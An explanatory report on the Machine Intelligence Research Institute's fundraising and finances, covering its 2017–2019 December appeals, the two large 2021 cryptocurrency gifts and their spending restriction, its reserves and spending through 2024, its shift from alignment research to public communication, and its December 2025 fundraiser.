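# The large cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI in 2021 and its years without a public fundraiser

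## How MIRI raised money before May 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. In the late 2010s its staff mostly did mathematics and software research on alignment, the problem of getting a very capable AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend. MIRI is funded by foundation grants and individual donations, and several of its largest individual donors got rich on cryptocurrency. In May 2021 it announced two cryptocurrency gifts worth about $20 million in total. It held no public fundraiser between December 2019 and December 2025, having called off its winter 2020 fundraiser about five months before it announced the gifts.

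In this report, a public fundraiser is a time-limited appeal with a stated target. MIRI usually held these in December and also calls them formal fundraisers. It accepts donations all year, so it still receives them in years without a fundraiser. ETH is ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). Reserves are the money and investments an organisation holds for future spending, and runway is how long they last at a given rate of spending. For example, $16M lasts two years at $8M a year. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. US charities report them on Form 990, the yearly return they file with the tax authority. MIRI's net assets are close to its reserves but not identical.

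### The fundraisers of 2017, 2018 and 2019

In a 2016 fundraiser, before the cryptocurrency boom, MIRI raised $589,248 from 251 donors, short of its $750,000 goal. It was MIRI's second-biggest fundraiser up to then.

A year later MIRI (2017) was spending about $1.9M a year and hoped to hire around ten researchers over the next two years, which would raise the budget to $2.8M in 2018 and $3.5M in 2019. It based its fundraising targets on having 1.5 years of runway, up from one year previously, and assumed that about a third of its donations before 2019 would arrive during the December appeal. The three targets were $625,000 to hire as planned in 2018, $850,000 to continue the plan through 2019, and $1.25M to grow faster than planned. The calculation included expected grants but no large surprise gifts, because MIRI thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls".

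MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that 358 donors gave $2,504,625 in that one month, twice the top target, and that 66% of it was cryptocurrency. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 in ETH near the end, 30% of the total. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in cryptocurrency, and three professional poker players used cryptocurrency to match $300,000 of other people's donations. The remaining donations, about $850,000 in ordinary money, would have been enough on their own to reach MIRI's middle target.

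The fundraiser was very well timed. ETH cost $773 on 1 January 2018, just after it closed (*Ethereum Price*). The price had been $343 in mid-June 2017, after ETH's first big spike, and reached $1,405 on 9 January 2018, the high of that first boom (Morris 2021, *Ethereum hits a record*). MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency, and spent just under $2.1M. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) describes the year as an outlier.

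By mid-December 2018 ETH had fallen to $83. MIRI had meanwhile changed how it set fundraising targets, and now tried to raise enough each year to cover the next year's costs (MIRI, 2018). It expected to spend $4.8M in 2019 and had raised about $4.3M by late November, so its first target was the remaining $500,000. The second target, $1.2M, would cover the top of its budget range. MIRI already had about 1.5 years of reserves, so it was raising money to grow rather than to stay open.

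That fundraiser brought in $951,817 from 348 donors, nearly two thirds of the way from the first target to the second. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* attributes only about 6% of the money to cryptocurrency holders. About 37% came from matching, where a sponsor adds money in proportion to what other donors give. The poker players' campaign alone matched $229,000. MIRI also won an ETH-matching experiment that rewarded charities for having many donors as well as large sums. MIRI received over 91% of the matching pot, but the price of ETH was so low that the campaign was worth only a little more than $31,000.

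The 6% understates how much MIRI depended on people who had done well out of ETH. Cryptocurrency made up 23% of the just over $5.1M MIRI received in 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019). Most of that was probably a single gift of $1.02M from a Canadian donor whom MIRI called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". This gift was larger than the whole fundraiser and came outside it. An anonymous gift of $1.01M in ETH in May 2017 also came outside a fundraiser. MIRI lists the two donors as different people, and the 2018 donor as someone who gave again in 2021. Of the three largest ETH gifts MIRI received before 2021, only Buterin's came during a December appeal, perhaps in response to it.

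In December 2019 MIRI (2019) asked for $1M. It had spent about $6M that year and expected to spend $6.8M in 2020, and reaching the target would have left it with 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves. It raised $601,120 from 259 donors. A fifth of that arrived in a single minute on 3 December, when Facebook was matching donations, as MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* recounts. (The drop in donors is somewhat smaller than it looks, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, and many more people than before gave anonymously.)

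| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | $625k, $850k, $1.25M | $500k, $1.2M | $1M |
| Raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
| Donors | 358 | 348 | 259 |
| Share in cryptocurrency | 66% | about 6% | not stated |
| Price of ETH on the next 1 January | $773 | $141 | $131 |
| MIRI's spending in the year | just under $2.1M | $3.75M | about $6M |

The 2017 fundraiser covered more than a year's spending, the 2018 fundraiser a quarter of a year's, and the 2019 fundraiser a tenth. Even if MIRI had hit its $1M target, the December appeal would have been a minor source of income by then.

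### Why the 2019 fundraiser fell short

MIRI listed eight possible reasons for the shortfall and said it did not know how much each one mattered. The first was the price of cryptocurrency, "especially ETH". Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price before giving again. The value of 1,000 ETH had fallen from $773,000 on January 1, 2018, to $131,000 two years later.

This explains well why 2019 was so much worse than 2017. It explains less about the fall from 2018 to 2019, since ETH was about equally cheap in both winters and cryptocurrency had been a small part of the 2018 total. Another item on MIRI's list fits that fall better, which is that MIRI took part in three matching campaigns in 2018 and only one in 2019. The two missing campaigns had been worth about $260,000, compared with a difference of about $350,000 between the two fundraisers.

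The oldest reason was secrecy. In November 2018 MIRI had announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", which meant that results stayed inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for the policy in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018). He worried that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider publication. He listed "a harder time attracting funding" among the drawbacks, because donors would see less of the work they were paying for. Drawbacks like these had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and it became workable in 2018 partly because money was less of a constraint. MIRI's good fundraising in 2017 therefore probably helped it adopt a policy that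 made later fundraising harder. By the end of 2019 several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy, or that they could no longer judge whether MIRI was a better use of their money than the alternatives.

Luck also affected the results. MIRI observed that between one and four large donors strongly affect each fundraiser's total, and that a fair number of them give only once or occasionally. In 2017, Buterin and Calderon together gave 45% of the total. In 2019, nobody gave more than $100,000 and only two donors gave more than $50,000. When so much depends on a few donors, a bad year may not have much of a cause, and the previous boom is no help in setting a target.

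The remaining four explanations are harder to check. A 2018 change in US tax law had led some supporters to adjust the size and timing of their gifts. MIRI had grown so much that some donors may have thought an extra dollar did less good there than it used to. Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs to donate had left them to work on the problems directly. And MIRI had been telling donors who asked that money now was worth more than money later, which may have led some to give earlier, in 2017 and 2018.

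None of this put MIRI in danger. It started 2020 with an estimated 1.2 to 1.4 years of cash reserves, or $8.2M to $9.5M at a budget of $6.8M. The low end of that range was only just below what it had wanted. The estimate was slightly too high because it included an expected $600,000 grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave half that amount.

### The 2020 grant and the cancelled fundraiser

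In April 2020 MIRI announced the largest grant it had ever received, $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy set the amount by pooling the judgments of a committee. Together with about $1.06M still due from a 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38M a year, roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. That yearly amount was more than seven times what MIRI's last fundraiser had raised.

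MIRI reported that $1.46M of the grant came through a new partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky 2019) had announced that Delo would at first supply around $5M a year for Open Philanthropy to give away. Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after Delo faced legal charges. It later added a correction saying that it had never received any money from Delo and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the grants in question. The size of MIRI's grant did not change.

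Even with this money, MIRI planned to hold a fundraiser in 2020. MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020), published on 23 October, gave the dates as 29 November to 2 January. This would let donors choose which tax year to give in, an idea MIRI had suggested after the 2019 shortfall. On 30 November, MIRI's *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that there would be no formal fundraiser that year. MIRI would still take part in Facebook's matching event the next day, and its donation page stayed open.

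MIRI (2020) explained this in December, giving two reasons. The first was that MIRI had already received strong support that year: $4.38M from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another funder of work on catastrophic risks), and about $1.1M from everyone else. MIRI wrote "Our funding situation is good" in a summary of the post for the forum LessWrong.

That was a fair description, though the figures are less reassuring. The three amounts add up to about $6.4M, and MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4M in 2020, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. But its net assets rose over the year from $8.62M to $9.56M, according to the Form 990 figures that the website Siviq collects. Net assets can rise even when a charity spends more than it raises that year, because it may record a multi-year grant when the funder commits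 to it. MIRI expected to spend between $6M and $7.5M in 2021, so it ended 2020 with about 1.3 to 1.6 years of runway, roughly what it had always aimed for.

The second reason was that MIRI no longer knew what it would be asking donors to fund. Since 2017 its leaders had put their main hopes in a largely secret line of research. Nearly all modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to improve its outputs, and the people who train these systems understand little of how they work inside. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would let people build AI they understood well enough to aim. In December 2019 Soares had described progress as slower than expected but steady. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares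 was unsure whether the problem was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Some staff were leaving, others were trying to rescue parts of the work, and MIRI was looking for a new strategy, which it would take some years to settle on. MIRI still welcomed donations, but it would "wait to make our case to donors when our plans are more solid".

MIRI did not rank the two reasons, but the dates suggest that the second mattered more in its change of mind. MIRI had known about the Open Philanthropy grant since April and had still scheduled a fundraiser in October. The December post also announced a new $563,000 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which may have helped, but that was small next to a $7M budget. The public verdict on the research was the bigger news, and it would have been awkward to ask donors for money in the same month that MIRI told them the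 main work they had been funding had not succeeded.

While MIRI was looking for a new plan, ETH reached the price that some of MIRI's donors had been waiting for. It was $730 on 1 January 2021 and, as Morris reported, about $2,771 on 29 April, roughly 21 times its price at the end of the 2019 fundraiser. MIRI announced the two large gifts the following month, about five months into a pause that it had begun before receiving them.

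## The two cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021

MIRI announced both gifts on 13 May 2021 in a short post, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The larger gift was 3,001 MKR from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MKR is a token that gives its holders votes in MakerDAO, a project on Ethereum that issues a currency meant to hold a steady value. MIRI had already sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each. The other gift, 1,050 ETH from Vitalik Buterin, had arrived the day before. MIRI valued it at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per ETH.

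The two gifts totaled $19.97M, which was 33 times what MIRI's last public fundraiser had raised and nearly three years of spending at the 2021 rate of $6.8M a year. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists $25.77M in contributions from MIRI's Form 990 for 2021, so two people gave over three quarters of that year's donations. MIRI's previous best year was 2020, with $7.63M. MIRI was not running a fundraiser when the gifts arrived, and it called Buterin's a surprise.

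### The terms

The MKR gift came with a time restriction under which MIRI could spend at most $2.5M of it in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 would become available in 2025. In its newsletter that month, MIRI compared this to "a multi-year grant".

The comparison is a good one, except that MIRI had all of the MKR money from the start and could earn a return on it while it waited. A funder that pays a grant in instalments keeps the unpaid part, and may run into trouble or change its mind before paying it.

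A schedule like this makes a charity less likely to hire quickly after a windfall and then lay people off when the money runs out. It also keeps some of the money available in later years, whatever happens to other donations. The yearly $2.5M was a little over a third of MIRI's 2021 spending. Added to the $4.38M a year from Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants combined, it was just enough to cover that spending. The Open Philanthropy money covered only 2020 and 2021, while the MKR money would continue for years.

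Such a schedule reduces flexibility. If MIRI had found a new plan in 2022 and wanted to double in size, it could not have spent the MKR money any faster. In practice, the cap probably never limited MIRI's spending. A charity can spend its unrestricted money first, so a cap on one gift limits its total spending only when the rest runs low. MIRI's unrestricted net assets were at least $8.99M at the end of every year from 2021 to 2024, which was more than it spent in any of those years.

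MIRI did not announce any limit on what it could spend either gift on. It wrote that Buterin had given the ETH "to our research program", but its post used the same phrase about Open Philanthropy's grant, which was for general support. The accounts also make an unannounced condition unlikely. MIRI had $13,968,747 in donor-restricted net assets at the end of 2021, according to Intellispect, a website that extracts data from Form 990s. Nearly all of that was the MKR money, as the next part shows.

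This freedom turned out to be useful because MIRI had just given up on its main line of research and did not yet know what would replace it. By 2025 it was spending more than twice as much on outreach as on research, a change that would have been harder to make with a gift restricted to research.

### The restriction in the audited accounts

US charities split their net assets into those with donor restrictions and those without. They count a gift like the MKR as income when it arrives, even if they cannot spend it for years. The part they cannot yet spend stays in the restricted category, and they move it to the unrestricted one as each release date passes.

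MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024) gives the time-restricted balance at the end of 2022 and 2023. The later balances come from MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024 and 2025. The 2021 figure below is inferred by adding back the $2.5M that became available in 2022.

| End of year | Still restricted under the terms in MIRI's post | Time-restricted balance in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,092,829 | $13,585,297 (inferred) |
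| 2022 | $10,592,829 | $11,085,297 |
| 2023 | $8,092,829 | $8,585,297 |
| 2024 | $5,592,829 | $6,085,297 |
| 2025 | $0 | $0 |

The balance falls by exactly $2.5M a year and then drops to zero in 2025, as the terms require. It reached zero because the last condition expired and any remaining money became unrestricted, not because MIRI had spent it all. MIRI's unrestricted net assets rose by about $3.2M in 2025, even though it spent more than it took in.

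These rules make MIRI's finances look more uneven than they were. The whole gift counts as income in 2021, so the Form 990 for that year shows a surplus of $18.8M. The 2022 form shows $1.9M of revenue against $5.3M of spending, but that revenue excludes $2.5M of the MKR money that became available in 2022 and that the donor had meant for that year.

The accounts for 2024 list $8.7M as available for general spending within a year. That figure excludes all donor-restricted funds, including the last $6.1M of the MKR money, which the donor's terms released in 2025. With that $6.1M included, MIRI could count on about $14.8M.

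The two columns of the table differ by $492,468 in every year until the last, probably because MIRI records donated cryptocurrency at its value on the day it arrives, and the MKR then sold for less. Adding back all the yearly releases gives a starting value of $16,085,297, or about $5,360 a token, which is 3% more than MIRI sold the tokens for. The 2021 Form 990 shows a net loss of $495,133 on sales of assets, only $2,665 more than the difference between the columns.

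The explanation is also consistent with MIRI's reported noncash gifts. At the higher value, the MKR and the ETH together come to $20.46M, just under the $20.58M that MIRI reported for the year. The explanation is still an inference from the totals, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. If it is right, the loss reduced MIRI's unrestricted money, and the accounts showed about half a million dollars more as restricted than the terms in the post did. This made little practical difference to an organisation of MIRI's size.

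### Selling the tokens

MIRI sold the MKR before it announced the gift, and it had almost certainly sold the ETH by the end of 2021. Its post gives no date for the ETH sale, but if MIRI had still held the 1,050 ETH at the end of the year, they should have appeared on its books at about $4.4M, their value when they arrived. Intellispect's extract shows only $126,637 on the line where cryptocurrency seems to belong. MIRI held exactly that amount a year later in two other coins, Stellar lumens and Ripple, and it raised only $6,712 from selling cryptocurrency in 2022.

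It probably got a good price, too. If the MKR explains all but $2,665 of that year's net loss on sales, there is not much room for a large loss on the ETH. (Gains on other assets could have hidden one.)

Buterin's gift was very well timed. ETH had risen by about half in the two weeks before it, from $2,771 on 29 April. The same 1,050 ETH would have been worth about $138,000 at the price on 1 January 2020. ETH gained 407% over 2021, according to CoinDesk, and ended the year at about $3,700. If MIRI had held the coins until then, they would have lost around $500,000, or 11% of their value when Buterin gave them.

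Cryptocurrency holders did much worse the following year. Prices slumped in January 2022 (Fortune, 2022) and fell further in May, when Terra collapsed. Terra was a stablecoin, a currency meant to hold a steady value, like the one MakerDAO issues. The trading platform FTX collapsed in November.

Selling early mattered more for the MKR than for the ETH because, under the time restriction, MIRI had to wait until 2025 for over a third of the gift, while its salaries and rent were in dollars. If MIRI had kept the tokens and sold only enough each year to raise $2.5M, it would have had to sell 481 a year at $5,196 each. If the price had halved soon after the gift, it would have had to sell 962 a year and would have run out early in the fourth year, with nothing left for 2025. The price could also have doubled, but a charity counting on the money to pay its staff has more to lose from a halving than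 to gain from a doubling.

MIRI did keep one cryptocurrency, Stellar lumens. It holds 979,542 of them, which it had recorded at $126,085. In January 2025 a new accounting rule required MIRI to value them at current prices, which made them worth about $327,000. By the end of that year they had lost 40% of that value, though they were still worth more than MIRI had first recorded. A 40% fall in the MKR would have cost MIRI $6.2M, or most of a year's spending.

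MIRI still faced some risk after converting the tokens to dollars, because it put part of its reserves into shares. At the end of 2021 it had $17.2M in cash and $12.0M in publicly traded securities. Its investments lost $2.1M in 2022, then gained about $4.8M over the next three years.

### The donors

Buterin was already one of MIRI's main individual supporters. In November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* put his total at $5,411,216, including any matching money his gifts had brought in. About $1.03M of that came before May 2021, most of it from the 2017 fundraiser. His 2017 gift of $763,970 was worth roughly 1,000 ETH at the price on 1 January 2018. He gave about the same number of coins in 2021, when they were worth nearly six times as much. MIRI's announcement gives no reason for the 2021 gift. In the same days, Buterin also gave to GiveWell, which recommends charities that work mainly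 on global health, and to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The timing therefore probably had more to do with Buterin's plans than with anything MIRI had just done.

MIRI's pages are inconsistent about the anonymous donor's history. The 2021 post describes someone who had given $1.01M in ETH in 2017, but MIRI's current donor list credits the 2021 gift to the 2018 donor. A 2024 copy of the list does the same, so the discrepancy is not recent. The 2017 and 2018 gifts were almost the same size, which would make them easy to confuse, but neither the post nor the lists show which account is correct.

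The mismatch hardly affects the total, because the donor had given MIRI about $16.6M by May 2021 whichever earlier gift was theirs. Open Philanthropy had given $14.8M by November 2021, which fits MIRI's statement that the anonymous investor had become its largest supporter ever.

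## What MIRI said and spent without a fundraiser, 2021 to 2024

On 6 November 2021, about six months after the gifts, MIRI announced in its newsletter that it would again hold no formal fundraiser. It used the same sentence as the year before and gave no reason, though the gifts were an obvious reason. Supporters could still donate through Facebook's matching event on 30 November, when Facebook would match the first $2M in full. In 2020, donors had used up this offer in less than two seconds.

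MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) and *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) did not mention fundraising. In the December issue, MIRI offered to pay $200,000 for a dataset of interactive stories annotated with the thinking behind them, and another $1M to make the dataset ten times larger. The $1.2M total was twice what MIRI's last public fundraiser had raised.

The newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed in April 2024, so MIRI had no issue in which to announce a decision in the winters of 2022 and 2023. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that MIRI planned to do some fundraising that year because its team was growing again, possibly including an end-of-year fundraiser, its first since 2019.

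### The December 2024 update

MIRI dropped the plan in December. Vermeer (2024) explained in *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* that MIRI had "just over two years of reserves", more than it had usually had when it held fundraisers. It expected to end the year with $16M. It had thought its reserves would be below two years by then, but it had spent less than expected in 2024 (a projected $5.6M) and the markets had done well. Most of its reserves were in US and foreign stocks and bonds. It expected to spend $6.5M to $7M in 2025, depending mostly on hiring.

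MIRI now aimed for at least two years of reserves, up from about 1.5 years in its earlier fundraisers. In December 2024 its reserves were just enough to meet the new target and well above the old one.

Vermeer said MIRI had not needed to raise money for some time because of "the major support we received in 2020 and 2021" and because it had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

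MIRI did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund communications and policy work. Vermeer thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, since the danger from AI was getting more attention and the argument for the new work was simpler and less technical. It might also be harder, in which case MIRI would have to change its plans drastically. MIRI invited donations and comments partly to find out how much support it could expect.

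This was a weak test, because the same post told donors that MIRI did not urgently need money. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with donors, complained that the update barely described what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed and said donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the next year. MIRI received only $173,568 in contributions other than grants in all of 2024, so the post cannot have brought in much by the end of December. But donors who held back might have disliked the new strategy or simply believed what MIRI said about its reserves. The fundraiser a year later was a better test. MIRI asked for $6M and raised $3.4M, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

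### Reserves and spending in the accounts

The figures below come from the Form 990 data that ProPublica publishes. The last column shows year-end net assets divided by that year's spending.

| Year | Net assets at year end | Spending | Contributions | Years of spending held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $9.6M | $7.7M | $7.6M | 1.2 |
| 2021 | $29.6M | $6.8M | $25.8M | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $23.8M | $5.3M | $1.6M | 4.5 |
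| 2023 | $19.7M | $6.9M | $1.2M | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $15.2M | $6.5M | $0.6M | 2.3 |

(The audited accounts give slightly different spending. The largest gap is in 2023, when the audit came to $7.1M, mainly because it included donated office space.)

MIRI spent $18.7M from 2022 to 2024 and received $3.4M in contributions. Open Philanthropy's large grant had covered only 2020 and 2021, and nothing of that size replaced it. MIRI's investments lost $2.1M in 2022, then gained about $1.5M in 2023 and $1.4M in 2024, so they made little difference over the three years.

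Even $3.4M overstates what donors gave to MIRI's own work, because some of it was for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI whose money MIRI holds. The balances MIRI reports for each restricted fund imply that all $921,000 of the restricted grants it received in 2023 went to AI Impacts, which leaves about $280,000 in cash for everything else. The equivalent figure for 2024 is about $286,000, which is 4% of that year's spending and less than half of what MIRI raised in its 2019 fundraiser alone.

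Based on its accounts, MIRI would have spent about $5.3M more over the next four years if it had kept spending at its 2020 rate. It would then have ended 2024 with about $9.9M, or 1.3 years of spending, which is roughly what it had when it used to hold fundraisers. The spending cuts therefore help explain why MIRI didn't need money, but the two gifts were worth nearly four times what the cuts saved.

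MIRI's projections for 2024 were somewhat optimistic. It spent $6.48M by the audited figures, 16% more than the $5.6M in the update, and ended the year with $15.0M in financial assets instead of $16M. These are large gaps for a forecast made in December. MIRI used about $0.56M of donors' money for the AI Impacts project in 2024 and may have left it out of the projection, but this would still leave about $0.3M of the extra spending unexplained. MIRI then spent $7.7M in 2025, more than the $6.5M to $7M it had expected. With hindsight, it had just under two years of reserves when it cancelled the fundraiser.

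Vermeer was right that the markets had helped. They had also become more important to MIRI, because it had been paying its bills out of cash and leaving its investments mostly alone. From the end of 2021 to the end of 2024, its cash fell from $17.2M to $2.2M, while its investments rose from $12.0M to $12.6M, or 84% of its financial assets. Another year like 2022 in the markets would have cost it around $2.2M, a third of a year's spending.

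### MIRI's finances without the gifts

The table gives a simple estimate of how much the gifts mattered by removing them from MIRI's accounts and changing nothing else. MIRI had $29.61M in net assets at the end of 2021. Without the $19.97M from the two donors, it would have had $9.64M. The table then adds each year's contributions and subtracts that year's spending, leaving out investment returns.

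| Year | Balance at start | Contributions | Spending | Balance at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $9.64M | $1.60M | $5.33M | $5.91M |
| 2023 | $5.91M | $1.20M | $6.88M | $0.23M |
| 2024 | $0.23M | $0.60M | $6.51M | −$5.68M |

On these assumptions, MIRI would have had less than two weeks of spending left at the end of 2023. About $0.4M of its net assets then belonged to AI Impacts, so its own money would already have run out.

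MIRI would have prevented this by raising money sooner, spending less, or both. By this estimate, it would still have had enough money at the end of 2021 for 1.4 years of spending. That was about as much as it had a year earlier, when it called off a fundraiser without knowing that the gifts were coming, so it might well have skipped a fundraiser in 2021 anyway. By the end of 2022, it would have had enough for less than a year of spending at its 2023 rate, well below the level at which it had held its earlier fundraisers. Without the gifts, MIRI would probably have needed a public fundraiser by December 2022, three years before it held one.

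That would have been a bad month to ask for donations, just after the cryptocurrency slump and the collapse of FTX. MIRI had reported in its February newsletter that Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire behind FTX, was launching the Future Fund, which would fund work on AI, among other things. MIRI had also not yet chosen the strategy it would have been asking donors to fund.

The least realistic assumption is that MIRI would have spent the same amount. It increased its spending by 29% in 2023, a year it began with more than $23M. An organisation with $6M would have been more cautious. Contributions could also have been higher, since some donors probably gave less because they knew about the gifts or because MIRI was not asking. Leaving out investment returns matters less, because they added only about $0.8M over the three years and a poorer MIRI would have had less to invest.

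### From research to public communication

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved towards public communication and governance in 2023. Yudkowsky started the public communication early that year with an article in *TIME* and a TED talk. In December, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on catastrophic risks from AI.

MIRI formally announced the new strategy in early 2024. Stewart wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change", with the aim, according to MIRI (2025), of convincing policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI expanded its communications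 team and set up a technical governance team to work out how regulations and international agreements could operate in practice. The governance team began with two people and hoped to have five to eight by the end of 2024.

The audited accounts divide MIRI's spending as follows.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.6M | $5.1M | $3.2M | $1.8M |
| Outreach | $0.2M | $0.9M | $1.8M | $3.8M |
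| Management and fundraising | $1.6M | $1.1M | $1.5M | $2.1M |
| Total | $5.4M | $7.1M | $6.5M | $7.7M |

Research spending fell by half between 2022 and 2025, though it peaked in 2023, the year MIRI began its move into communication. Some of the 2023 research spending was probably for AI Impacts, which used about $1M of restricted money that year. The larger change came after 2023, as outreach spending doubled in 2024 and again in 2025.

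MIRI moved further from its old work than these categories show. It said in a footnote to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that its governance work largely counts as research. The $1.8M for 2025 therefore pays for a good deal of policy work as well as what MIRI called "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

MIRI spent much of its 2025 outreach money launching *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It spent $350,000 on advertising that year, up from $250 the year before, and nearly $1M on outside contractors for outreach. It received $378,000 from book sales and royalties, but reported spending far more than that to produce and promote the book.

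Staff were MIRI's largest cost throughout these years. In 2024, MIRI spent $6.5M, including $4.3M on salaries. According to ProPublica's data, Yudkowsky's pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $599,970 in 2024, or 9% of MIRI's spending that year. Another employee, Edward Kmett, had received almost the same amount, $599,902, in 2021.

The gifts let MIRI hire for the new teams in 2023 and 2024 without first persuading donors that its new strategy was good. But this also meant that MIRI learned very little about whether donors agreed. By the time it held a public fundraiser, it had already spent two years building an organisation that might have been hard to fund.

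### The complaint about public accounting

The demand for more detail came up again in the comments on the 2025 appeal, where one reader asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the previous several years. The reader understood that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, but argued that while this might be reasonable with large private donors, it was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. Even if MIRI could not describe some projects, the reader argued, it could describe the others and give the costs and staff hours of the secret ones.

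A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason. MIRI published some outputs and, in some years, partial breakdowns of its budget. But it wanted the freedom to try "a bunch of different weird things", each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying each one. Some donors were happy to pay for that. Others wanted to buy a specific, known product, and the employee thought they should give MIRI less of their money.

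The reader was not satisfied, objecting that plenty of other charities change direction and run unusual projects, yet still have to explain to donors which projects succeeded and how they know. The employee then said that, in their personal view, the theoretical research on how intelligent agents reason had been a "slam dunk", as had the book. The research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee could not help much in predicting future projects, since MIRI intended to try things it had never done before.

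The complaint is weaker about budgets than about outputs. MIRI publishes audited accounts for every year from 2016 to 2025, so the employee understated what is available by saying that breakdowns exist for some years. But the accounts come out late, with auditors signing those for 2022 in November 2023 and those for 2023 in October 2024. The accounts also divide the work only into research and outreach, so they show that MIRI spent $5.1M on research in 2023, but not which projects it funded or what those projects produced.

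The reader had a better case on outputs. MIRI spent roughly $11M during the 21 months in which it published no newsletter. Yudkowsky and others appeared in public for much of that time, and MIRI later listed many of the results, but a donor had little information for judging the organisation as a whole. The employee's argument for flexibility is a good reason not to promise particular results in advance, but a much weaker reason not to report afterwards what MIRI tried and how much each attempt cost.

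MIRI's large reserves probably contributed to the problem. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, it published its plans and budget when it asked for money, then reviewed how the fundraiser went. It had less reason to do this once it could pay its staff for years without asking for donations. The employee described MIRI's finances as a core administration that needs continual funding plus a "preexisting pool of resources" it can allocate more or less freely. For most of 2021 to 2024, the bulk of that pool came from the two gifts.

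## The return to public fundraising in December 2025

MIRI opened its next public fundraiser on 1 December 2025 with a target of $6M. It called this its first fundraiser in six years. The previous one was in December 2019, and MIRI held none in the five Decembers between them. The new target was six times the 2019 target and ten times what that fundraiser raised.

### How MIRI set the target

MIRI still wanted two years of reserves. Its appeal gave a median budget of $8M for 2026, so it needed $16M in reserve (MIRI, 2025). It expected to end 2025 with $10M if nobody gave more, which would leave it $6M short.

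Most of that shortfall comes from the two-year standard. Under MIRI's 2017 target of 1.5 years of runway, the same budget would have required $12M, so a $2M fundraiser would have been enough. The $10M it already expected to have would have lasted 15 months, about as long as the reserves it held at the start of 2020. MIRI's reserves were shrinking by about $5M a year, but it was not about to run out of money.

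The $8M budget included $3.2M for outreach, $2.3M for research (mostly the governance team) and $2.6M for operations. Between $0.6M and $1M of the total was for new staff. MIRI wanted to hire people to follow AI news and coordinate responses to it, to measure which arguments worked on the public, and to keep up relationships with journalists and allied organisations. It had about seven people working on communications and did not know whether it would add one or two more or many more, partly because it did not know what it could afford. The budget behind the fundraising target therefore depended partly on how much donors gave.

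MIRI also set a stretch target of $10M. Reaching it would have brought its reserves to $20M, enough for two years of spending at $10M a year, which was near the top of its budget projections.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match, dollar for dollar, the first $1.6M that other donors gave by 31 December. MIRI would lose any part of the $1.6M that donors did not match. To reach $6M, it needed $4.4M from donors. None of its earlier fundraisers had brought in much more than $2.5M, even counting matching money.

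### The result

About 350 donors gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI. This earned MIRI the full match and brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. (MIRI's recap also gives the total as $3,409,437, which is $7,000 more than the sum of its parts and probably a typing error.) Excluding the match, donors gave only 41% of the $4.4M that MIRI needed from them.

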